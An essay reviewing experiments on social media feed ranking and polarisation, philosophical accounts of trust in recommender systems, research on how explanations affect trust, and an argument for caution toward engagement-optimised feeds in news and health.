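*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. A browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit hid posts and comments that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. After six weeks, participants with filtered feeds had symptoms of anxiety and depression 0.15 SD worse than the control group's, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

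Some people in the control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, with no effect on their mental health, so missing posts alone can't explain the result. The researchers think the filter cut people off from their friends. A friend's angry post about a parking fine is unpleasant, but it also tells you how the friend is doing. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm to mental health was greater among people who got more of their feed from peers.

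The analysis included only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although people were no more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their much larger experiment. Their methods reordered, replaced or added posts, and may have left more of people's conversations with friends intact than filtering did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also collected answers about politics, but kept them for a separate study. Their results show a possible drawback of filtering, but not whether it makes people less polarised.

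### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change in political attitudes |
| Facebook: a third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change in eight attitudes |
| Copy of YouTube: more one-sided suggestions | 23 minutes on average | No consistent change in opinions |
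| X: chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in affective polarisation |
| X: ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No significant change in either |
| X: 91% less exposure to hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| X: 23% more exposure to hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
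| Facebook, X and Reddit: five other ranking methods | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.027 SD lower |
| Bluesky: engagement ranking instead of chronological | 8 weeks | Users saw their network as more hostile, but didn't post differently |
| Facebook, X and Reddit: toxic posts hidden | 6 weeks | Symptoms of anxiety and depression 0.15 SD worse |

Some of these results are compatible. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not an effect of 0.027 SD. With the same design, a study needs about 16 times as many people to detect an effect of 0.03 SD as one of 0.12 SD. Experiments that find no effect can therefore rule out large average effects, but not effects as small as those other experiments have found.

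Platforms also differ in how much of their content is political. About half the posts in X's ranked feed in 2023 were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The differences in how researchers defined political posts are too small to explain this gap, so a change in ranking can affect far more political posts on X than on Facebook.

The difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off could explain why a chronological feed didn't change the attitudes of Facebook users, Instagram users or people already using X's ranked feed. It can't explain everything, because removing hostile posts did change how these X users felt. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts a person follows.

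The attitude that researchers measure also matters. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities. Many people had probably not thought much about the investigations into Trump before 2023, but they had felt warmly or coldly towards each party for years. Yet reordering hostile posts changed people's warmth towards the other party within a week.

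Part of that change may have been temporary. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their opponents right after reading tweets selected by Twitter's ranking, but seven weeks of the ranked feed later that year did not change affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, when the posts were still fresh in their minds. The six-month experiment, which found a smaller effect, is better evidence that an effect can last while a new ranking stays in place.

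Like most A/B tests, these experiments also don't measure any effect that ranking has on what people post. If a platform's usual ranking rewards outrage, everyone in the experiment sees angrier posts from politicians, including people on a chronological feed, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect. Stray and colleagues expect their methods to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, given how political parties responded to Facebook's changes in 2018. Testing it would require changing the ranking for whole countries or regions at once, so that the people posting noticed the change as well as the readers.

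## What it means to trust a recommendation, and when people do

How much a post affects someone should depend partly on whether they trust the feed that showed it to them. Suppose a woman tells a colleague over lunch that Instagram is full of rubbish and only wants her money, then scrolls through it for two hours that evening. A researcher who asked whether she trusted Instagram would count her as a sceptic, but one who looked only at her screen time would count her as a fan. She may not be contradicting herself, because people can rely on something without trusting it.

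### Relying without trusting

Relying on a recommendation means acting on it, whatever one thinks of its source. A woman who watches whatever Instagram plays next is relying on it to fill her evening.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, held that trust is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. They relied on him, but not on his good will, because he didn't keep to his routine for their sake. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. If he had promised to wake one of them, that neighbour could have felt betrayed.

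Another of Baier's examples is closer to a social feed. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, the customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They no longer trust the people around them, but they can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions, because more poisonings would hurt profits. The woman can rely on Meta to keep her entertained for much the same reason. On Baier's account, her remark at lunch is consistent with how she spends her evening. If Instagram is dull one night, she has reason to feel disappointed but not betrayed.

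This account covers only trust in things that have a will. The woman could trust the baker or Meta's managers in this sense, but not the ranking model, which can't wish her well or ill.

### Trust in things

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people mean it literally when they talk about trusting ropes, ladders and their own memories. In this sense, to trust something to do a job is to be disposed not to question whether it will. A novice climber who hangs on a rope while telling herself that it will hold is relying on it without trusting it. An experienced climber trusts the rope, because she no longer thinks about it and can concentrate on the rock. Nguyen trusts an online calendar in the same way, going to whatever is listed and assuming that a blank afternoon is free.

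Such trust can also end in something like betrayal. People are annoyed when a bookshelf collapses, but they often feel betrayed when their memory starts to fail. Nguyen argues that this is because memory had been part of how they think and act. Phones and social networks can become part of people's thinking too.

Another philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, would say that anger at a broken phone is really anger at the company that made it. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know how worn it is, whatever the manufacturer intended, which seems right. Nguyen also replies that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand or control them. This is less convincing for feeds, because people at X and Meta choose the weights, even if they can't foresee every result. A user whose feed has misled her therefore has somebody to blame.

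### Two hours of scrolling

Nguyen imagines a memory researcher called Esi, who spends her working life showing that memory is unreliable and admits that hers is too. Yet she never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast. Esi trusts her memory because she questions it only in general and accepts each particular memory.

The woman on the bus may be like Esi. Suppose that during her two hours a man in a video says that magnesium cures headaches, and she orders some without looking it up. She is trusting a stranger's claim. Later she notices that her sister hasn't posted for a month and assumes her sister has been busy. Here she is trusting the feed to show her what her sister posts, just as Nguyen trusts the blank calendar. When she laughs at a video of a dog falling off a sofa, no trust is involved, because there is nothing to question.

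Her two hours on Instagram therefore prove only that she relies on it. She may not even have expected to enjoy the next video, since she may have kept watching without deciding to. To find out whether she trusts the feed, a researcher would have to see how she uses what she watches.

The woman probably doesn't distrust her feed either. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Katherine Hawley's distinction between distrust and the mere absence of trust. Someone who distrusts the ground tests every step, as people do on ice, while someone who merely lacks trust in a hiking path walks normally and looks down when it gets bumpy. Two hours of distrust would be exhausting, so she probably treats most of her feed like the path.

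People may also trust a feed without realising it. Baier remarks that we notice trust as we notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted. The Facebook users who blamed their friends when posts did not appear had trusted the feed to show everything.

### Calibrated trust

Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust in a source well placed. In a person, it includes competence, good will and knowing the limits of the job. Baier describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The babysitter means well but has taken charge of something the parents didn't entrust to them.

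Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's reliability for the purpose at hand. John Lee and Katrina See set out this idea in a 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Berkovsky, Taib and Conway (2017), in *How to Recommend?*, call this one of the most accepted definitions. People who trust a machine too much use it for things it can't do, and people who trust it too little miss help it could have given.

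Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, meaning that a person should trust each function of a machine as far as that function deserves. Suppose the woman enjoys 80 of every 100 baking videos that Instagram shows her, and 50 of the 100 recipes work. Asked how far she trusts her feed on baking, she says 65%. That is the average of the two figures, so it is too low for the videos and too high for the recipes. If she acted on it, she would skip videos she would have liked and waste ingredients on recipes that fail.

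She can correct some of these errors more easily than others. She knows within seconds whether a video amuses her, and by the next morning whether the bread has risen. She may never find out whether magnesium helped her headaches, because most headaches go away anyway. Experience will therefore calibrate her trust in Instagram's predictions of what she will like much better than her trust in what people say in the videos. Even well-calibrated trust can become outdated when the system changes. Nguyen points out that the basic workings of Google Search could change without users knowing, and X has changed its weights several times in a few months.

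### Four things she could be trusting

Baier suggests asking what a person is trusted with, as well as who is trusted. For a recommended video, there are at least four answers:

| What she trusts | What she expects of the sourdough video | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| The taste match | She will enjoy it | Watch it |
| The truth of the item | The recipe works | Bake the bread |
| Its importance | It deserves her attention more than what she isn't seeing | Find out what the ranking passed over |
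| The platform's motives | Instagram chose it for her benefit | Read the company's internal records |

A person can have one kind of trust without the others. The woman thinks Meta only wants her money, so she expects the next video to be one she will watch. A news story can be true and interesting but trivial. A feed that shows someone five reports about a footballer's divorce and none about a new tax serves her badly, even if all five are accurate.

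### What surveys ask about

Most surveys don't separate these four things. In 2023 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in dozens of countries about ways of selecting news. Only 30% agreed that selecting stories automatically from what they had read or watched before was a good way to get news, down from 36% in 2016. Some respondents might have agreed because such stories interest them, and others might have disagreed because they feared missing something important. Only 27% thought that selection by editors and journalists was a good way to get news, so the low figure for algorithms may largely reflect suspicion of anyone who selects the news.

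The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Americans under 30 had at least some trust in the information they got from social media, and nearly the same share trusted national news organisations. "Information" could mean a cousin's wedding date or a stranger's medical advice, and we can't tell from the answers which of these young people had in mind.

Blassnig, Mitova and colleagues (2024), in *User Perceptions of News Recommender Systems and Trust in Media Outlets*, surveyed people in five countries. Respondents trusted an outlet less if they thought it used recommender systems more, though this depended on the benefits and dangers they saw in such systems. The survey measured trust in the outlet, not in its recommendations. The causation could also be reversed, since people who already dislike a newspaper may assume that it uses algorithms.

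People make finer distinctions when researchers interview them. For *I must have clicked on something* (2026), researchers showed 24 people news recommendations based on their own reading, then interviewed them alone and in groups. Participants judged the recommendations by their relevance, by the news organisation and its business model, and by how much algorithms already filter the rest of the media. Relevance is close to the taste match, and the business model concerns motives. A survey that reports a single trust score combines these judgements.

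### When a number on the screen changes people's ratings

A recommendation can influence people who haven't decided to trust it. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films they had already rated. For some films, the site displayed a prediction that matched the person's earlier rating, and for others the researchers moved the prediction one star up or down. People's new ratings shifted towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Yet users who saw altered predictions were less satisfied with the site, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong.

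Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published similar experiments in 2013, using television programmes and jokes that people rated straight after watching or reading them. Those who had seen an artificially high prediction gave higher ratings than those who had seen a low one. With jokes, the further the researchers moved the prediction, the further the ratings moved. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number one has just seen. In these experiments the effect also seemed to depend partly on trust, because it was weaker when people had reason to doubt that the system was reliable.

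Neither study shows whether participants enjoyed the programme more, or enjoyed it just as much but were unsure whether to give it three stars or four. They were also rating entertainment, which has no correct rating that they could have relied on instead of the anchor. People might be harder to sway when they know what to look for, as someone who knows how a loaf should look does when judging bread.

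Social feeds rarely show predicted ratings, but they do show likes. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues tested the effect of similar votes on a social news site by randomly giving some of about 100,000 comments a fake first vote. A fake upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while other users mostly cancelled out the fake downvotes. Because the experiment used a real site whose users didn't know they were in a study, it is better evidence about feeds than laboratory studies of film ratings. However, it tested the influence of other users' votes, not of a high position in a feed, which is shown without a number.

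### Algorithms and human advisers

Experiments that compare algorithms with human advisers seem to contradict one another. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

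Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. In one experiment everyone got the same advice, but participants who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people.

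Also in 2019, Michael Yeomans and colleagues compared a simple recommender system with humans at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The system did better than strangers and better than the person's own friends and relatives. People still preferred to rely on humans, partly because they thought they understood how a human chooses a joke. Explaining how the system worked made them more willing to use it.

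Several differences between the experiments help reconcile the results. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make errors, whereas Logg's got advice with no record of past mistakes. People choosing one adviser for a bonus must rely on that adviser entirely, while people revising an estimate can combine the advice with their own opinion. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The subject may also matter, since people think judging humour takes a human, but it can't be the whole explanation because Logg's participants also favoured the algorithm when predicting romantic attraction.

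The woman on the bus sees her feed make mistakes every evening. Going by Dietvorst's results, this should put her off, and it may well be why she says she doesn't trust it. But she can skip a bad suggestion with one swipe, and nobody offers her a human editor to choose her videos instead. Algorithm aversion can therefore affect what she tells her colleague without reducing her screen time.

### What explanations do to trust

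Evidence is mixed on whether explaining recommendations makes people trust them, as companies and regulators often hope it will. This is partly because studies measure different things. Henriette Cramer and colleagues (2008) gave 60 people one of three versions of a system that recommended works of art. One version explained why it had chosen each work, one displayed how certain it was, and one did neither. The explanations made people accept more of the recommendations but didn't make them trust the system more. Berkovsky and colleagues cite this study as evidence that transparency contributes to trust, but it found an increase in acceptance, which is closer to reliance.

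A longer explanation can also earn less trust than a short one. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course who marked one another's essays, after which an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students whose mark was lower than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short account of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when Kizilcec also showed students the raw marks and how the algorithm had changed them. The explanation made no difference to students who got the mark they expected. Each group was small, because the 103 students were split between three levels of explanation, but the pattern is plausible, because people mainly want reasons when something has gone against them.

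#### The same films with different explanations

The experiment by Berkovsky and colleagues comes closest to separating the objects of trust. They recruited 102 people online and showed them lists of films from three supposed recommenders. In one part of the study the three lists held the same films and only the accompanying text differed. One mentioned awards, stars and box-office takings, one named similar films that the participant had said she liked, and one gave the average score on IMDb, a film website. Participants then picked a recommender in answer to several questions:

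| Question | Awards and stars | Films you liked | IMDb score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which knows most about films? | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Which best reflects my interests? | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Which is most honest and unbiased? | 32% | 23% | 46% |
| Which is most trustworthy overall? | 33% | 28% | 39% |

(The paper's list of questions labels the second and third the other way round from its discussion. The order here follows the discussion, which fits participants' own comments.)

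Each of the first three questions had a different winner, and the last, on overall trust, had no clear winner. A researcher who had asked only that last question would have concluded that explanations hardly matter. Participants chose among three options, so choosing at random would give each about 33%. The percentages don't measure how much anyone trusted any of the recommenders.

In another part of the study, participants chose between films grouped by genre, films presented by a pictured person, and films with star ratings. At first, 30% found the star ratings most trustworthy overall. This rose to 51% after they read one sentence about how each recommender supposedly worked. The sentence for the star ratings mentioned popularity on IMDb, and some participants said they trusted a score based on many people's votes.

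#### The Amsterdam experiments

In *Is explanation the cure?*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, Wang (2026) tested what an explanation should contain. A local explanation gives the reason for one recommendation, such as an actor the viewer has watched before. A global one describes how the system works in general. A joint one gives both, for example that the software compares films with the viewer's profile and that this film is a 75% fit.

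*When recommendations are explainable* (2026), the published version of the film experiment, recorded the eye movements of 277 participants. Joint explanations gave people the best understanding of the system, both by their own account and when tested. Joint explanations in plain text also raised trust modestly, but those with illustrations didn't. People who looked at an explanation for longer understood more, but didn't trust the system more.

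A second experiment used news recommendations and a broader sample of Dutch people. Explanations again improved understanding, mainly among people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled with it and had a better opinion of it. Trust rose for only some of these people. *The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 1,088 Dutch people, which aimed to identify the groups most vulnerable in online news and entertainment. Those with the least AI knowledge and skill were typically older and less educated, so the people who most need explanations may benefit least from them.

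Wang suggests that explanations first improve understanding, which then leads to better-calibrated trust. The first step has good support, but the second rests on an exploratory analysis. To show calibration, an experiment would need to give some people a good recommender and others a poor one, and find that explanations raised trust in the good one and lowered it in the poor one. Wang's experiments varied the explanations but not the quality of the recommendations.

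*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports a larger experiment, in which 717 people saw a mock-up of a system the Dutch police use. Every kind of explanation the researchers tried raised trust and made people more willing to follow the recommendation. The sample was representative, so this result is firmer than those of the small studies of art and films. But people dealing with the police have more at stake than people choosing a film, and the police don't earn advertising money when someone follows their advice.

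### Explanations with nothing in them

If trust rises whenever people read an explanation, it may rise for a bad explanation too. Ellen Langer and colleagues showed this in 1978 by having a researcher ask people in a photocopier queue to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said that she was in a rush, 94% did, and when she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none, and only being in a rush made people more likely to agree.

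Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on a recommender system for nutrition. Thirty people received real explanations, empty ones or none, and trust was similar with real and empty explanations. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it suggests that empty explanations may earn similar trust but doesn't reliably measure the difference.

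In a less obvious example, the film study, Berkovsky and colleagues compiled the lists of films in advance, and all three recommenders offered the same ones. The text that named films the participant liked therefore can't have been the real reason for the selection. This explanation was plausible but not faithful, yet 41% said that the recommender using it reflected their interests best. The result shows that participants couldn't tell that the explanation was false, or didn't mind. It doesn't show that false explanations work as well as true ones, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

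People in the photocopier study accepted an empty reason when the favour was small, and watching a 30-second video is a very small favour. They might read a label more critically if it accompanied advice to stop taking a medicine, but that isn't safe to assume, because on a feed the advice may look just like the previous video.

### From films to feeds

Most of these experiments involved films, jokes or art. Berkovsky and colleagues point out that such recommendations carry little risk and that people often know some of the items already, so they can spot a bad suggestion. Someone who sees *The Godfather* on a list of romantic comedies can tell that something is wrong with the list. The woman on the bus has never heard of the man who recommends magnesium, so she can't spot a problem in the same way.

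Experiments also put explanations where people will see them, while on many platforms the user has to press a button to see one. Wang cites research in which people often ignored explanations or misremembered having seen them, so a label that raises trust in a laboratory may do little on a feed. Experiments are also short. A participant uses the system for half an hour, whereas the woman has used Instagram for years. According to research that Berkovsky and colleagues summarise, people form their trust in a shopping recommender mostly in their first few encounters with it, and it changes little after that.

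The findings about taste probably carry over best. If a label mentions videos she liked, she may well expect to enjoy the next one more, as the film viewers did. The studies are much less informative about whether that trust extends beyond taste. Suppose the magnesium video carries the label "because you watch videos about headaches". The label is true, and it gives her reason to expect the video to interest her. But she may also take it as a sign that the advice suits her, or that somebody has checked it. An experiment could test this by randomly adding such labels to accurate and inaccurate health videos, then asking viewers separately whether the video interested them and whether they believed it.

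## The argument for caution, premise by premise

If the woman takes the label on the magnesium video as a sign that somebody has checked the advice, she is drawing a conclusion from the fact that Instagram showed it to her. Such conclusions are often sound. When a pharmacist keeps forty brands of painkiller and puts one of them on the counter, a customer has some reason to think well of that brand. Whether a place in a feed gives her a similar reason depends on four premises:

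1. The fact that an item was selected is a reason to think it worthwhile, true or typical only so far as the selector's criterion tracks that quality.
2. An engagement-optimised feed selects by predicted reactions, which differ from those qualities in known ways.
3. The user usually can't tell which items this affects.
4. When a source's criterion may differ from the quality a person cares about, the difference is hard to see and a mistake would be costly, she shouldn't take the source's selection at face value.

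So when a mistake would be serious, a user shouldn't treat an engagement-optimised feed's recommendation alone as a reason to think the item is worthwhile, true or typical.

This rule covers only what a recommendation is evidence of. A recommendation is decent evidence that people like her have reacted to similar videos. The rule doesn't imply that magnesium is useless or that she should watch less. If the man in the video cites a clinical trial, the trial is just as good as if she had found it in a library.

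### When being shown raises the odds

Suppose 20% of the videos Instagram could show a user are worth her time, and the ranker picks 2% of those and 1% of the rest. From 10,000 videos, it picks 40 of the 2,000 worthwhile ones and 80 of the 8,000 others. A video on her screen then has a 40 in 120 chance of being worthwhile, or 33%. If the ranker picks both kinds at the same rate, the chance stays at 20%, and its choice is no evidence that a video is worthwhile.

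| How readily the ranker picks worthwhile videos, compared with others | Chance that a video on her screen is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 11% |
| Equally readily | 20% |
| Twice as readily | 33% |
| Ten times as readily | 71% |

If one item in five is worth a user's time, and the system recommends those items twice as readily as the rest, two thirds of what she sees still isn't worth her time. A recommendation can therefore be real evidence in an item's favour even when the item is more likely than not to disappoint.

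The same ranker can be in different rows for different qualities. It may be ten times as likely to pick a video she will enjoy as one she won't, but equally likely to pick true and false health claims. Its success at picking videos she enjoys is no reason to expect it to favour true claims.

Some philosophers compare a high ranking to testimony, meaning someone's word that something is true. Devesh Narayanan and David De Cremer argue that people treat a search engine's algorithm as if it were asserting that the top results are true. They call this "bent testimony". Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, sees search engines as ways of classifying information, not as sources of testimony.

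The dispute may affect whom to blame for a false result, but the premise about selection holds either way. Something can be evidence without being testimony, as smoke is evidence of fire. A listener can ask whether a human speaker is sincere and knows the subject. Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, point out that these questions are of little use with a filter. Every author in a feed may be honest and competent, and the feed may still be one-sided because of which authors were included.

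### Treating a feed as a sample

A feed can mislead someone who believes none of the posts in it, if she uses it to judge what other people think. Suppose 10% of the posts available to her express a hostile view, such as that cyclists deserve to get hurt, and the ranker picks these posts at three times the rate of others. Out of 1,000 posts, it might pick 30 of the 100 hostile ones and 90 of the other 900. Hostile posts then make up 30 of the 120 in her feed, or 25%. If she treats the feed as a representative sample, she will think hostile posts are 2.5 times as common as they are.

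Psychologists call this mistake selection neglect. *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs* (Brundage, Little and You, 2024) shows that, in general, the share of something among a person's observations is proportional to its true share multiplied by the chance of observing it. Rare views gain most in relative terms. With the same threefold preference, a view in 1% of available posts would fill 2.9% of the feed, nearly three times its true share, while a view in half of them would fill 75%, one and a half times its true share.

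She could correct the distortion if she knew that the ranker was three times as likely to show her a hostile post as any other post. Dividing the 30 hostile posts by three leaves 10 against 90 others, which gives the true share of 10%. But users don't know this ratio, and it probably differs from topic to topic.

The feed can be a fair sample for some questions and a biased one for others. *Calling Bullshit*, a book about misleading statistics, explains that a sample needs to be random only with respect to the question being asked. Voters from the first ten pages of the phone book will do for an election poll, unless having a name that starts with A is correlated with political preference. The woman's feed may be a fair sample of how people spell "bicycle", but it is a poor sample of how angry they are about bicycles, because anger affects which posts get replies.

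People neglect how the information they see was selected, even when they know exactly how the selection works. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

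Suppose someone sees 130 and guesses "above", and the other five numbers are 50, 70, 110, 130 and 150. The computer reveals the last three, so the four visible numbers average 130. A careful participant would work out that the two hidden numbers must be below 100, count them as 70 each, and answer 110. (The true average is about 107.) Many participants instead averaged only the numbers they could see. When Enke added a reminder about the hidden numbers, this neglect fell by about half, so it seems that many people had not thought of them.

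Social media users have a harder task, since nobody has told them the rule. But Brundage and colleagues warn that few if any studies directly test selection neglect outside the laboratory. Someone who concludes from an angry feed that people are angry may know that the feed exaggerates but underestimate by how much. That would be a more reasonable mistake than forgetting the hidden posts, but she would still have a false belief.

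Even a perfect correction would give her only the share of posts, which can differ widely from the share of people who write them. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what percentage of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment in an 18-month period. The average guess across three surveys was 41%, while the figure from Reddit data was 3%. Participants in the first survey were nearly right about how much of the site's content those accounts wrote, guessing 38% when the actual figure was 33%. They had overestimated the number of accounts and underestimated how much each one posted.

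The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. The 3% of accounts are those with comments that nine in ten readers would call severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, 33% of accounts qualify. The surveys also don't show that ranking caused the error, since someone who read every comment on Reddit in order could make it too.

### Where reactions and quality differ

The angry replies, regretted videos and cliffhangers described earlier are all cases in which a reaction is a poor guide to worth. Mark Zuckerberg described a broader pattern in 2018, writing that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) objects to his calling this pattern natural, because ranking gives people a reason to write such posts, but it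 doesn't dispute that the pattern exists.

Miller and Record make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. They see no good reason to assume that a filter's criteria correlate with reliability, objectivity or truth. The argument for caution doesn't depend on a stronger claim. If a ranker is equally likely to pick true and false health videos, users can't tell from a video's place in the feed whether it is true. But where a platform demotes claims that fact-checkers have rejected, a video's appearance in the feed may be slight evidence that it is true.

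The premise that users can't tell which items are affected is less secure. Users can't see the predictions behind a result, but people trust many things without seeing how they work. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* considers four broad kinds of reasons that people can acquire about a web device without inspecting how it works. A track record is an obvious candidate. Few people could explain how a fridge works, but they trust theirs because it keeps their milk fresh.

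The woman can likewise judge her feed's recipes by how often they have worked, whatever criterion the ranker uses, so the premise is too strong for recipes. It holds for headache cures, which she can't easily check, and for the hostile view about cyclists, because she gets no clear sign when she overestimates how many people share it.

### Music, shopping, news and health

What counts as a good recommendation differs between domains, as Milano, Taddeo and Floridi note in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (2020). For an online shop, it may be one that ends in a purchase. For a news site, it may be a story relevant to the reader, with clicks as the measure. A hotel-booking site that aims to help people decide has to consider what each customer is trying to achieve, which is harder to measure. The case for caution varies accordingly:

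| | What the user wants | How well predicted reactions track it | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | A song she enjoys | Well | Within a minute |
| Shopping | A product that suits her and is worth its price | Fairly well | When it arrives, or when it breaks |
| News | Stories that are true and important | Poorly | Often never |
| Health | Advice that is correct and safe for her | Poorly | Late or never |

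The harm a bad suggestion does and the time it takes to check matter as much as the criterion. Suppose checking a suggestion takes five minutes. A bad song wastes three minutes at most, so checking songs is pointless. But suppose one in a hundred of the health tips a user follows would delay proper treatment and cause 40 hours of illness. The average loss per tip is 24 minutes, so five minutes of checking is worthwhile even if it catches only a quarter of the bad tips.

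The argument barely applies to music. A recommendation is good evidence that a listener will like the music, which is all she wants to know, and she can check by listening. She would go wrong only if she inferred something more, such as that everyone her age is listening to the same singer.

How soon people can discover a bad choice matters more than whether they paid for it. Buying a sofa is close to choosing music in this respect, because a customer who dislikes the sofa finds out when she sits on it. Personalised ranking left Wayfair's customers better off. The buyer of an investment fund, however, may wait ten years to learn whether it was a good purchase. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* reports that both novice investors and financial professionals were misled by advertisements with selected performance figures, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

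Readers can often check whether a news story is true by spending a minute looking for it elsewhere. Its importance is harder to judge, because that depends on what the feed left out. The quickest check is to look at a front page that somebody chose for a reason other than engagement.

When a feed gives health advice, how harmful its errors are can matter more than how often it is right. Philosophers disagree about whether rare but extreme errors make an algorithm unreliable. Humphreys argues that such errors have a distinct effect on reliability however rarely they occur, while *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends the view that a high frequency of accurate outputs indicates reliability. If 99 of 100 tips are harmless but the other leads a diabetic to stop taking insulin, the woman has reason to be cautious whether or not the feed counts as reliable.

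### Who is the best judge of her interests?

A woman who watches videos of dogs falling off sofas knows better than anyone else whether she likes them. If a philosopher told her that her evening had been worthless, she could fairly answer that it was hers to use as she liked. On this view, giving people more of what they choose respects them, and warning them about the feed is condescending.

But the ranker only infers her judgement from her behaviour, which is often ambiguous. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, lists six possible explanations for stopping at a video for twelve seconds, including that his spouse was talking to him. Anyone who believes that the woman is the best judge should want her to do the judging herself, rather than assume that the ranking already reflects her judgement.

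Being the best judge of her interests also doesn't make her a good judge of pharmacology.

The objection does hold once she has watched a video and decided, on reflection, that she was glad she did. How it reached her is then irrelevant, because her own experience is better evidence of its worth than any selection could be. The objection also holds against critics who would apply the rule to harmless fun, where a mistake wastes half a minute of her time.

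### Editors and friends

Newspaper editors also choose stories that draw a reaction, because they need readers. Brundage and colleagues quote a saying among journalists: "You never read about a plane that did not crash." A reader who judged flying by the front page would greatly overestimate how often planes crash. Partisan channels select more deliberately. Brundage and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid heavy viewers of Fox News to watch CNN for four weeks. The two channels covered markedly different things, and the viewers who switched changed their beliefs about how biased Fox was. Friends, too, send articles to look clever or in the hope of winning an argument.

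All of this is true, and the premises about selection and cost apply to editors and friends as much as to feeds. Someone who distrusts her feed but believes whatever is on a tabloid's front page has not understood the argument. An engagement-ranked feed is more worrying than a decent newspaper in two respects. One is the criterion for choosing what to show. A good editor will drop a story she believes is false even if it would sell. In a University of Exeter article, Silvia Milano describes recommender systems as "automating some editorial judgements", but an engagement ranker mostly doesn't automate the judgement that a story is false.

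The other is that a newspaper's selection is public, so a rival paper or an annoyed reader can point out what is missing. Only the woman sees her feed. Miller and Record also repeat Pariser's argument that people don't choose their filter, but this point is less convincing now that many people know their feeds are personalised and open them anyway.

A friend also has the advantage of being able to explain her advice. Brown imagines his partner asking him whether to accept a new job. If he says "You should", his answer is useful to her because he has known her for fourteen years. "You should; you'll cut your commute time in half" is more useful, because she can decide how much she cares about commuting. Milano and colleagues report that recommendations based on similar users have been compared to word of mouth, but they note that word of mouth can work through trust and shared experience.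 The woman on the bus doesn't know whose behaviour put the sourdough video in her feed.

Friends know only what someone shows them, and a feed may pick up on more, so friends are not always the better source. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things with lesbian themes. He defends this way of using a feed because she treated the recommendations as a question to think about, not an answer.

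He also invents Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and starts avoiding her relatives. In fact, she gets the posts because of her neighbourhood. Farah took a recommendation as evidence about herself without knowing which fact about her had produced it. The rule warns against this mistake, which doesn't depend on whether the posts were true.

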